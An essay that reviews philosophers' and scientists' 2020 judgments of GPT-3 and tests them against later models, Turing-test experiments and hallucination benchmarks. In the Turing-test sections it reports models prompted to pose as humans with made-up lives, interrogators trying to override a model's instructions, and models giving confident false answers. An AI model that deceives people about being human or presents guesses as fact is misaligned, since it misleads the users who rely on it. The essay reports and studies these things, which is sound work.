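# Philosophers' early assessments of GPT-3 and how they fared

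## What GPT-3 was, and who judged it in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began letting outsiders try it that June. It produced stories, press releases, working computer code and news articles that readers had trouble telling from human ones. Within weeks philosophers, linguists and cognitive scientists were arguing in print about whether such a program could understand anything, mean anything by its words, or refer to anything with them. Several also predicted what the next models would or would not do. Those models now exist, so readers can check these predictions, although how much they can check depends on what each author claimed and about what sort of system.

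### How the model worked

The basic idea dates back to at least 1948, when the mathematician Claude Shannon produced imitation English with little more than a shelf of books. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) starts from his procedure to explain present-day systems. Shannon opened a book at a random page, read until he came to a particular word, and wrote down the word that followed it. He then looked for that new word in the same way. The result sounds like English for a few words at a time but then stops making sense, because each choice depends only on the word before it.

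GPT-3 does the same job with far more context. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and it takes in up to 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). It is trained to predict the next token in a text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "The cat is on the", where a likely next token is "mat". The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap between the prediction and the token that came next.

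The model generates text by repeating that one step. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives an example of a prompt, the text a user supplies for the model to continue: "The first person to walk on the Moon was". The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To use invented figures, "Neil" might get 85%, "a" 4%, "the" 3% and "Buzz" 1%, with the remainder spread over all the other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, most probably "Neil", and adds it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text and gives "Armstrong" about 99%. After that, several tokens are plausible. A full stop would end the sentence, a comma would probably lead to "who", and "in" would lead to "July" or "1969".

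The loop never revises an earlier word. If the first word drawn had been "Buzz", the network would have continued from there and probably produced a fluent sentence crediting Aldrin. The same prompt can also yield different sentences on different tries, so a single striking output, good or bad, is weak evidence about the model. *Talking About Large Language Models* stresses that, in a sense, a person who types this prompt is asking which words are likely to follow it, given the statistics of a vast body of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. Much of the argument in 2020 was about whether that difference matters.

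Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, and a second, more selective collection of web pages made up 22%. The rest came from two collections of online books and from English Wikipedia. Apart from its size, GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's, so it was mostly a test of what a larger model could do.

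GPT-3's size gave it in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no further training. Until then, engineers usually fine-tuned a model, retraining it on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. With GPT-3, a user could instead type a few English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and get a French translation back as the most likely continuation. GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning tasks on the spot or recognising patterns from its training, which is close to a philosophical question.

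One of their results shows how much GPT-3's score could depend on the prompt. In a test called LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The same network got 76.2% right with no examples in the prompt, 72.5% with one example in a fill-in-the-blank layout, and 86.4% with several examples in that layout. The previous record was 68%. Brown and colleagues explain that an ordinary language model has no indication that the test requires exactly one word rather than some other sensible continuation. Several examples make this clear, but one is apparently not enough. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for the way a test draws an ability out of a model, above all through the wording of the prompt. A low score may reflect poor elicitation, but nobody can tell whether it does from the score alone.

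The GPT-3 of 2020 also had no instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model answer requests instead of merely continuing text. OpenAI's post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) illustrates the difference with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the example OpenAI printed, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a six-year-old, then relativity, then the big bang. This is a reasonable continuation, because the original request could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. Anyone who typed a question into GPT-3 in 2020 therefore risked mistaking a continuation of the text for the model's best answer.

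Two more limits of GPT-3 matter to the philosophical arguments. It was trained only to predict text, without images, actions or human feedback, and it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. Its parameters stayed fixed after training, so anything it could use from the current conversation had to fit within those 2,048 tokens.

Few people could try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and most readers saw only excerpts that someone else had chosen to post. OpenAI (2020) opened the model on 11 June in a "private beta" to users whose requests it approved. Tens of thousands of people applied to its programme for academics, and the company began with a very small number of them, giving priority to research on fairness and representation.

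### The texts and their authors

The linguists Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, made the most systematic of the arguments in *Climbing towards NLU*, presented at a computational linguistics conference in July 2020. Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on form, the observable marks or sounds of language, has no way to learn meaning. Their examples were GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model, but readers applied the argument to GPT-3 almost at once. A commenter on the philosophers' symposium linked to the paper as a reason to doubt that models "trained like GPT-3" would ever fully understand language.

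The philosopher Annette Zimmermann edited that symposium, which appeared on 30 July on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. Titled *Philosophers On GPT-3*, it has nine short pieces by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues.

| Contributor | Post in 2020 | Subject of the piece |
|---|---|---|
| David Chalmers | New York University | Whether GPT-3 points towards general intelligence |
| Amanda Askell | Research scientist, OpenAI | What the model can do and how to assess it |
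| Carlos Montemayor | San Francisco State University | Language, attention and intelligence |
| Annette Zimmermann | University of York | Bias and justice |
| Justin Khoo | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Bots and free speech |
| Regina Rini | York University | Online talk once machines join in |
| C. Thi Nguyen | University of Utah | Machine-made art and its training data |
| Henry Shevlin | University of Cambridge | People's feelings towards chatbots |
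| Shannon Vallor | University of Edinburgh | Understanding as continuing work |

Zimmermann presented these as "brief thoughts" meant to prompt discussion, and thanked the contributors for writing on "very short notice". The hurry shows in two small errors. Chalmers gave the network 98 layers, where Brown and colleagues list 96, and Shevlin put its training text at 45 terabytes, which was the size of the main web collection before OpenAI filtered it down to 570 gigabytes. No argument depends on either error. Still, it would be unfair to read a page of quick reflection as a considered theory, and the contributors might have qualified some of their boldest sentences given another month. Askell, a philosopher by training, worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so she knew the system far better than the other contributors and had a stake in it.

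On 22 August, *MIT Technology Review* published the most hostile of the early assessments, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Marcus and Davis (2020) held that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Gary Marcus is a psychologist and the founder of two AI companies; Ernest Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. They based their case on examples, but OpenAI had put off their repeated requests for access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They acknowledged that this kept the sample small and might have hidden further problems.

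Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, and Massimo Chiriatti, a technologist at IBM Italy, published a journal commentary, *GPT-3* (2020), in November. They had used the system themselves, and they admired its prose but denied that there was any intelligence behind it. Other philosophers had already written about GPT-3, including Raphaël Millière, whose essay *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020) appeared in Nautilus in September. Millière later wrote, with Buckner, the survey that contains the cat and mat example above.

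### What changed after 2020

Later models differ from GPT-3 in much more than size. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, the default for its customers. OpenAI had tuned it using example answers written by paid workers and the workers' rankings of its outputs. The workers preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned model with 175 billion. OpenAI suggested that the tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it took less than 2% of the computing and data of the original training. If so, some of the failures that critics recorded in 2020 were failures to draw out abilities it had. GPT-4V added image input in 2023. Reasoning training grew out of the finding, covered in later revisions of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), that models solve more problems when the prompt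 leads them to write out intermediate steps, even if it only adds "Let's think step by step". From 2024 developers trained models to do this at length before answering. They also connected models to tools such as web search and program execution, and then used them as agents that carry out long tasks over many steps. The leading public models of late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, come after all of these changes. None of them is text-only as GPT-3 was, so an argument about text-only models does not automatically extend to them.

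### Four kinds of claim

Whether a later success counts against something a philosopher wrote in 2020 depends on what kind of claim it was, and the texts contain four kinds.

Some of these assessments are claims about performance, such as that GPT-3 got a particular sum wrong when given a particular prompt. Anyone with access could check them at the time, though results could vary with the wording of the prompt and with random sampling. Others are forecasts, such as Chalmers's statement that human-level artificial general intelligence, a machine able to think across subjects as broadly as a person does, was "still probably decades away". People can check that forecast as time passes, provided they agree on what counts as human-level.

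An in-principle claim is that a kind of system could never do something, however much its makers improve it. Bender and Koller make one when they write that the language modelling task "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They limit the claim to systems trained only on string prediction, so a model that has learned from photographs cannot refute it. A more powerful text-only model could refute it only by doing something the argument rules out. Millière and Buckner complain that such sweeping claims about neural networks often allow no finding to count against them. This worry is fair, but it applies to some of the 2020 arguments much more than to others.

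Conceptual claims are about whether a word such as "understands" or "intelligent" applies, and behaviour alone may not settle that. Floridi and Chiriatti hold that failing Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, shows that the machine is not intelligent, but that passing does not show that it is. If they are right, no amount of good conversation could show that GPT-3's successors are intelligent. A critic can still dispute their view by arguing about what intelligence is.

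Readers and writers easily confuse these kinds of claim. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) describes how later papers cited Bender and Koller as though they had found a specific defect in recent models that better training might fix. This treats an in-principle claim as a report on performance, and it invites the reply that the defect has since disappeared, which does not address the original argument.

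A single sentence can also move from one kind of claim to another. In her contribution to Zimmermann and colleagues, Vallor describes understanding as a labour that a mind keeps up over a lifetime. A system without that labour, she writes, falls short of intelligence in just the ways GPT-3 does, "as will its next, more powerful version". The sentence assumes that GPT-3 was visibly failing, which is a claim about performance, and it forecasts that the next model will fail in the same ways. It also rests on a thesis about what intelligence requires. That thesis is partly conceptual and partly in-principle, because she goes on to say that predictive models like GPT-3 cannot do this work. A later model that stopped making GPT-3's mistakes would prove the forecast wrong. It would also weaken the thesis, though not necessarily refute it, because Vallor said that the missing labour caused GPT-3's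 visible failures. Floridi and Chiriatti did not take this risk with their point about the imitation game.

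## Testing GPT-3 with questions

In the same commentary, Floridi and Chiriatti described a kind of question that should distinguish a machine from a person, put one to GPT-3 and printed the reply. Several critics tested GPT-3 this way between 2020 and 2022. They asked questions any adult could handle and took a silly reply as a sign that the program understood nothing. Defenders replied that the critics had asked their questions badly.

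### Questions that give a machine away

Floridi and Chiriatti call a question reversible if the answer reveals whether a person or a machine gave it, and irreversible if it doesn't. They take these terms from computing. A NOT gate is reversible because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees its output can work out the input. An exclusive-or gate is irreversible because it outputs 1 whenever its two inputs differ, so an output of 1 leaves open which input was the 1. Mowing a lawn is also irreversible if a robotic mower and a person called Alice do it equally well, since nobody can tell from the grass which of them cut it.

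Sums, factual questions and yes-or-no questions are irreversible on this account, even when the answer is wrong. What the two call semantic questions require a grasp of meaning and context, such as how many feet fit in a shoe or what sorts of things one can do with a shoe. Answers to these may reveal their source, "at least until now". The two call that qualification essential and add that semantic questions could become irreversible too, so their claim was limited to the systems of 2020.

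Floridi had seen judges ask the wrong questions at a 2014 contest where he was also a judge. Some people announced afterwards, wrongly in his view, that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. A BBC journalist had asked the chatbot whether it believed in God and whether it liked ice cream, yes-or-no questions that a machine could get through by tossing coins.

The commentary reports three tests of GPT-3. In the first, GPT-3 solved x + 4 = 10 correctly but answered 50000 instead of 60000 for x + 40000 = 100000. Brown and colleagues had already published scores showing that its arithmetic got worse as the numbers got longer. The result also fits badly with the theory it was meant to illustrate, which treats sums as irreversible. Few adults who can solve the first equation would get the second one wrong, so the wrong answer is a fairly good clue that a machine produced it.

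For the semantic test, Floridi and Chiriatti asked GPT-3 how many feet fit in a shoe. GPT-3 wrote a short scene in which a boy says he doesn't know, a man tells him "Ten", and the boy then asks how many inches are in a yard. Floridi and Chiriatti took this as irrelevant language from a program with no grasp of meaning. *Imitating Imitation*, a 2021 reply, points out that the printed prompt began with a small letter and ended with a stray closing quotation mark. On the web, a line that ends in a quotation mark usually belongs to a story or an interview, so dialogue was a reasonable output for a program built to continue text, though a poor answer to the question. The boy's last line even plays on the two meanings of "feet".

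Access to GPT-3 was still restricted, so the reply tested this on the much weaker GPT-2. Given the same prompt, GPT-2 also wrote dialogue. When the prompt had "Question" before the question and "Answer" after it, GPT-2 wrote "One" on its first attempt and attributed the remark to the journalist H. L. Mencken.

The stray quotation mark turned up again in the third test, which asked what GPT-3 thought about Black people. The output reads like a report of an interview with a man who says he has no problem with Black people but does not want to be around them, and who shrugs off his own use of racist slurs. Floridi and Chiriatti took it to mean that GPT-3 reflected some of humanity's worst tendencies. *Imitating Imitation* objects that the program attributed these opinions to a character, and that a newspaper could print the same passage as reporting. It accepts that models trained on web text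 reproduce prejudice, and doubts only that this output shows it. That doubt seems right. The passage is some evidence of which stories the training text makes likely, but Floridi and Chiriatti give neither the settings nor the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether the output was typical or the worst of many.

### The 157 prompts

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis published every prompt and reply behind their magazine article, from 157 runs in August 2020. Each prompt describes an everyday situation and breaks off, and GPT-3 has to continue it sensibly. Marcus and Davis graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

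Marcus and Davis also wrote, with good reason, that these numbers are "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and thrown out the ones it handled well without recording how many. Some of the remaining prompts were near-duplicates that they reran after correcting a typing error. A 45% success rate on such a list doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, so neither the model's critics nor its defenders can use it as evidence. Marcus and Davis firmly discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress.

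The list is more useful for comparing runs of the same prompt. Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same text each time. His preferred settings allowed some randomness. The two settings often led to opposite grades.

| Situation in the prompt | At temperature 0 | At Summers-Stay's settings |
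|---|---|---|
| A thirsty person with a cold adds grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it | The drinker dies (failure) | The drinker's brother looks on in alarm (failure) |
| A dining table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half (failure) | Take the table apart (success) |
| Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette | The butt gets stuck in the glass (success) | A digression about a cremation association (failure) |
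| At a birth, the mother is in Barcelona and the father in Tokyo | Born in Barcelona (success) | Born in Tokyo (failure) |

*GPT-3, Bloviator* printed the endings with the sawn door and the cremation association. It linked to the full list but did not mention that GPT-3 had also produced an acceptable ending to both stories. The mixed results bear out the article's main complaint, that GPT-3 was never reliable, because the program took the table apart on one run and sawed the door in half on another. But the acceptable endings make it harder to maintain the subtitle's stronger claim that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

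Some of the grading is also open to argument. In one prompt, rain soaks a sack of flour, and GPT-3's answer was to dry it on a table in front of a fan. Marcus and Davis counted this as a failure because wet flour has to be thrown away, which is true, but plenty of people would try the fan. The grape juice death is much harder to excuse. GPT-3 produced it again at temperature 0, even after Marcus and Davis had corrected a missing word in the prompt. Their explanation was that phrases about having a cold, smelling nothing and drinking anyway tend to come before a poisoning in stories, so GPT-3 supplied the usual ending without working out whether the mixture was dangerous.

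### Nonsense questions

Two years later, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender (not the linguist Emily Bender) asked GPT-3 questions that have no sensible answer. Hofstadter printed a set of them in his Economist essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. They asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, and it answered toast and fruit. GPT-3 also answered that a grain of salt dropped on the Andromeda galaxy would break the galaxy into an infinite number of parts.

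Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He added a point missing from the earlier tests, that most users give such a program easy questions whose answers already appear somewhere in public text, then credit it with thought when it gets them right. A question that applies concepts where they make no sense has no stored answer. Someone who has the concept of a bridge sees at once that nobody moved one across Egypt. GPT-3 gave a date, so Hofstadter inferred that there were no concepts behind its answers at all.

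He thought that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might one day recognise absurd questions. He considered consciousness a separate matter and at least decades away, although he asked readers not to hold him to that estimate.

A year later Hofstadter had changed many of his views. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023) prints parts of a podcast interview from that June, in which he says his core beliefs about the world "start collapsing". He had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come near a human mind. Now he thought they might be far more intelligent than people in perhaps five years, or perhaps twenty, and this terrified him. He was also surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals pass only from input to output. He even felt that with GPT-4 there was something that merited the word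 "I".

Hofstadter did not retract the 2022 questions in the interview, and he did not change his mind about everything. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience outside text as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. It is consistent to think that a machine may soon outthink people and that it should not be trusted on facts.

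### The reply from elicitation

Adam Sobieszek and Tadeusz Price answered Floridi and Chiriatti in 2022. They accepted that GPT-3 wrote nonsense about the shoe, but denied that anyone had really asked it the question. They compared the method to that of a psychologist who searches the internet for her question and writes down whatever words come next as her subject's reply. They argued that to get an answer, the tester has to make an answer the likely continuation.

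In a later test, researchers added wording to the prompt to mark what followed as question answering, and looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the next word. The text drifted off topic when the prompt was only the question, but "one" became the most probable next word when they added the wording. The network was the same in both cases, so whatever produced "one" was already there when Floridi and Chiriatti ran their test.

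In July 2020, Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as how many eyes the sun has and how to "sporgle a morgle", and it answered as if they made sense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that Nick Cammarata of OpenAI then put a short introduction before the questions, saying that a brilliant AI would answer normal questions and reply "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples. GPT-3 began to reject nonsense. In a longer test with more examples, it rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The one nonsense question it failed to reject was about the volume of a square, which people also get wrong.

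These are good scores for a program that supposedly could not tell sense from babble, but to some extent GPT-3 was sorting questions by whether they looked like the nonsense examples in the prompt. It at first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. Both examples beginning with "How" happened to be nonsense, and once the tester had added two sensible ones, GPT-3 answered correctly. The final tally counts that answer as a success and leaves out eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of the eight, including how to spackle a wall (too close to "sporkle a morgle") and why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

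Davis (2022) suspected much the same after a LessWrong user called "rictic" reported success using a "yo be real" prompt on Hofstadter's questions. He guessed that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that "yo be real" suited both nonsense and questions that nobody would bother to ask. He therefore gave GPT-3 three possible replies: the answer itself, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. GPT-3 then replied "yo be real" when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, which is an odd but meaningful question. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Davis printed every example he ran with this prompt and judged that GPT-3 did better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, though he called the sample very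 small and the program "certainly not reliable".

Prompts that warn of nonsense also call for caution because they make nonsense easier to detect. Suppose a question contains an odd pairing of words that is ten times as common in nonsense as in sensible questions. If only one question in a thousand is nonsense, as might be true of ordinary text, that clue raises the chance of nonsense to about 1%, so answering normally is still the better bet. If the prompt suggests that one question in three is nonsense, the same weak clue raises the chance to 83%, which is enough to justify calling the question nonsense. People need no such warning when they hear about a bridge crossing Egypt, and Hofstadter could fairly say that this was his point.

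Marcus and Davis had anticipated this reply. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* they presented their own rewording of the grape juice prompt, which added an introduction about dangerous and harmless mixtures and offered two answers to choose from. GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe, though a guess would have been right half the time. They objected that "you have no way of knowing in advance" which wording will produce the right answer. Someone who tries wordings until one works must already know the answer, so the method doesn't help a user who needs the program to supply it.

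This objection was decisive for anyone deciding whether to rely on GPT-3 in 2020, but it did not settle what the network had learned. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* states that a tester can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but can never prove that it doesn't, because a slightly different prompt might do better. Sobieszek and Price argue similarly that if some prompt reliably brings out good answers, the network must contain the basis for them, and that a run of trick questions cannot show that a failure marks a permanent limit. They also accept part of the objection, since they treat the difficulty of finding the right prompt as a real limit on what such models can do.

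Success can also mislead. *Imitating Imitation* also got GPT-2 to say that one foot fits in a shoe by first giving it two absurd questions, each with the answer "One". The tester had supplied the answer, and GPT-2 went on, unprompted, to say that a giraffe has one leg. A fair test therefore needs a prompt fixed beforehand and enough new questions to reveal a planted pattern. Hardly anyone ran such a test on these questions while GPT-3 was new.

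### How much one answer reveals

Sobieszek and Price also replaced the division into reversible and irreversible questions with a measure. They borrowed the idea from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that infers hidden traits from answers to questionnaires. Here the hidden trait is being human. A judge begins with no idea whether the respondent is a person or a machine, so each has a probability of one half, and then sees an answer. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

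P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) ÷ [P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)]

The two starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90% of people answer "one" to the shoe question and that a badly prompted GPT-3 does so 30% of the time. After hearing "one", the judge should put the chance of a human at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If better prompting or a better model raises the machine's figure to 88%, that chance falls to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.88), or about 0.51, and the judge learns almost nothing from the same answer to the same question.

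Whether a question exposes a machine therefore depends on how much its answers differ from people's, which varies with the machine, the prompt and the people, so questions can't be sorted as neatly as Floridi and Chiriatti sort them. Sums can be revealing because people and GPT-3 make different mistakes. Trailing zeros, for example, make a sum easier for a person but did not help GPT-3. Yes-or-no questions can be revealing too. Sobieszek and Price recall that when Salvador Dalí appeared on the television quiz *What's My Line?* in 1957, he said yes to almost everything, until a blindfolded panellist asked whether he was a human being.

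Trivia works the other way, because a correct answer suggests a machine. If 2% of people can answer an obscure question and a machine can answer it 80% of the time, a correct answer leaves a probability of only about 0.02 that the respondent is human. Sobieszek and Price predicted that trivia would be a better way to catch future models than trying to make them produce nonsense, unless developers deliberately limited the models' memory.

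The measure also shows why a conversation can distinguish a person from a machine when a single question can't. With the first set of figures, each "one" is three times as likely from a person as from the machine. Five such answers to independent questions would raise the probability that they came from a person from 0.5 to more than 0.99. With the second set, they would raise it to only about 0.53. When a machine's answers to each question are this close to a person's, even a whole conversation does little to tell them apart, provided that the judge keeps to questions of that sort.

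### What later models did

Later models soon answered many of the original questions. In *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a user reports trying some of Hofstadter's questions on GPT-4 and getting correct answers. Arithmetic questions that move a few zeros are also no longer much of a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

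These results refute the idea that the failures would last. But the old questions and the complaints about them have been online for years, so newer models may well have been trained on both. A good answer today about Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore weaker evidence than a good answer to a new absurd question. The Turing test avoids this problem because each judge makes up new questions in a live conversation.

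In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in the three-party form Turing proposed. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered the plan in advance and ran 1,023 games with two groups, 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. An interrogator who could not tell the difference would pick the machine as the person half the time.

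Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the actual person as the human in 73% of its games. They picked LLaMa in 56%, too close to half to separate it from the people it competed with. Both models had been prompted to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The figures for ELIZA and GPT-4o were 23% and 21%.

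The size of that drop matters to the 2020 dispute because, five years after GPT-3, the models still clearly passed with one prompt and clearly failed without it, even though instruction tuning had spared most users the search for a prompt that worked. According to UC San Diego, Bergen suggested that the models can pass for people but may be worse at working out for themselves how to do it. This is close to what Marcus and Davis had objected to, though here a person had to supply the idea of whom to imitate.

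Floridi and Chiriatti had noted that Turing's prediction was wrong. He expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a forecast separate from his pass mark, though people often confuse the two. To pass, a machine had to make interrogators go wrong as often as they would in a game between a man and a woman. The forecast came true about 25 years late. Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 fooled interrogators in 36% of games, so they were right in 64%.

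Judges were still often fooled when they had more time. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. With a persona prompt, GPT-5 passed for the human in 59% of games and LLaMa again in 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%. Shared local knowledge seemed more likely to help judges, since the San Diego students, who could ask each other about the campus, did slightly better than the online group. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested something similar in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be as high as two in three.

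Semantic questions have largely stopped being reversible for ordinary judges, as Floridi and Chiriatti allowed they might, but some questions still expose a machine. Most interrogators made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. Jones and Bergen found that those who said something strange, or tried to override the machine's instructions, identified it most accurately. Both tactics are closer to Hofstadter's method than to small talk. Odd questions were still a good way to identify the models of 2025, though these models handled them far better than GPT-3 did.

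The forecast about trivia has held up. According to Dolan, judges tended to think someone was human if they made small spelling mistakes or seemed not to know about a topic. Sobieszek and Price had thought developers would need to engineer a handicap, but the persona prompt supplied much of it. Without removing any of GPT-4.5's knowledge, the prompt had the model play somebody who would not show it.

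### Plausible answers and true ones

Sobieszek and Price made a bolder forecast. They argued that models like GPT-3 are built to produce plausible text, that later generations would be too, and that such models could therefore not pass a Turing test that checked whether their answers were true. Summers-Stay had made the first point more casually in 2020, in a message that *GPT-3, Bloviator* quotes. He compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who has only read about the world in books, never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know.

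They argue that a network has to compress its training text, storing regularities because it cannot store every sentence. This works well for translation or writing code, where a rule learned from old cases applies to new ones, but less well for facts such as a politician's birthplace, which no rule can derive from his career. GPT-3 wrote that the British politician John Prescott was born in Hull. He was born in Prestatyn in Wales, but he had studied in Hull and later represented it in Parliament, so the network had produced a town of the right sort with strong links to his name. Its errors tend to be close to the truth in this way, and hard to spot.

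The other two steps concern the word "true". Training text mixes news with novels, lies and honest mistakes, and nothing in the task of predicting the next word marks which sentences describe the real world. A user can't fix this by adding "answer truthfully" to the prompt. In a detective story, the true answer to who committed the murder is the one that fits the story. Sobieszek and Price argued that for a program that has only text to go on, "truthfully" can only mean consistent with the text at hand. They doubted that training on factual writing alone would help enough, since the problem of storing individual facts would remain.

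The conclusion about the Turing test fared badly, and its weak point is in their own wording. They required a machine to tell the truth consistently "or at least be sufficiently plausible" to fool an inquisitive questioner, yet they thought such models were good at being plausible. Jones, quoted by UC San Diego, calls the test "a game about lying for the models". In the San Diego experiments, the winning machine posed as a young person with a made-up life.

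The claim that models would go on preferring plausible falsehoods needs a different test, one that lets them decline to answer. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes such a test, called AA-Omniscience. The test puts 3,000 open-answer questions to each model and scores accuracy separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate. A hallucination is a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, which include those it declines.

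Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and declines to answer 16. With a rate of 4%, it gives only one or two wrong answers and declines the rest. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, but a user can rely on it far more at the lower rate.

Those two rates are among the firm's results for October and November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 50%, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy, but the rate was somewhat higher in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

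A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would score zero. The firm therefore also publishes an index that, according to Artificial Analysis, rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals.

Sobieszek and Price were right that models after GPT-3 would still guess when they lacked the answer. Six years later, one of the strongest models in the world still guesses wrongly in such cases more often than it declines, and users who cannot check the answer have little warning that it is wrong. But the range across models, from 4% to 59%, is hard to reconcile with the idea that later generations would inevitably inherit the problem at full strength. All of these models first learned to predict text, so the differences between them probably come from what their developers did afterwards. The original argument covered models that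 only continue text, and Gemini's good result does not refute it for those. Sobieszek and Price were wrong to extend it to later models, because they expected training to still consist only of text prediction.

Declining to answer is also a more modest skill than telling true claims from false ones. A model might learn to decline when its memory of a fact is weak, yet still confidently repeat a popular mistake that is common in its training data. The hallucination rate counts both that mistake and a wild guess, so even the 4% does not show whether a model has learned to track the truth or only the strength of its memory.

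## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

While Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter judged GPT-3 by its answers, Bender and Koller asked what a program of this kind could learn from its training data. They argued that text alone can't teach a program meaning, and they thought anyone could see this by thinking about the set-up before running an experiment. They also predicted what such a system would get wrong, and one of those predictions had already failed by the time they presented their paper.

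### Words, intents and the link between them

Suppose someone in a stuffy office says "It's warm in here" to a colleague sitting by the window. The form is the sound of those four words. The communicative intent is what the speaker wants to bring about by saying them, in this case getting the colleague to open the window. The words don't mention a window, so the colleague has to work out the intent.

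Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation in the mathematical sense, a set of pairs. If E is the set of all expressions in a language and I is the set of all communicative intents, the meaning relation M is a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression e to an intent i that a speaker can use it to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller's relation M pairs each expression (e) with the intents (i) that a speaker might use it to convey. It pairs "It's warm in here" with getting the window opened, and also with recommending the house, because an estate agent might say the same words to a buyer in January. To understand an expression is to recover the right i from e in its context. Bender and Koller also place a standing meaning between expression and intent, which the words keep in every context. In this example, the standing meaning is that the temperature is high. A listener gets from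 the words to the standing meaning by knowing the language, and from there to the request to open the window by knowing something about offices and colleagues.

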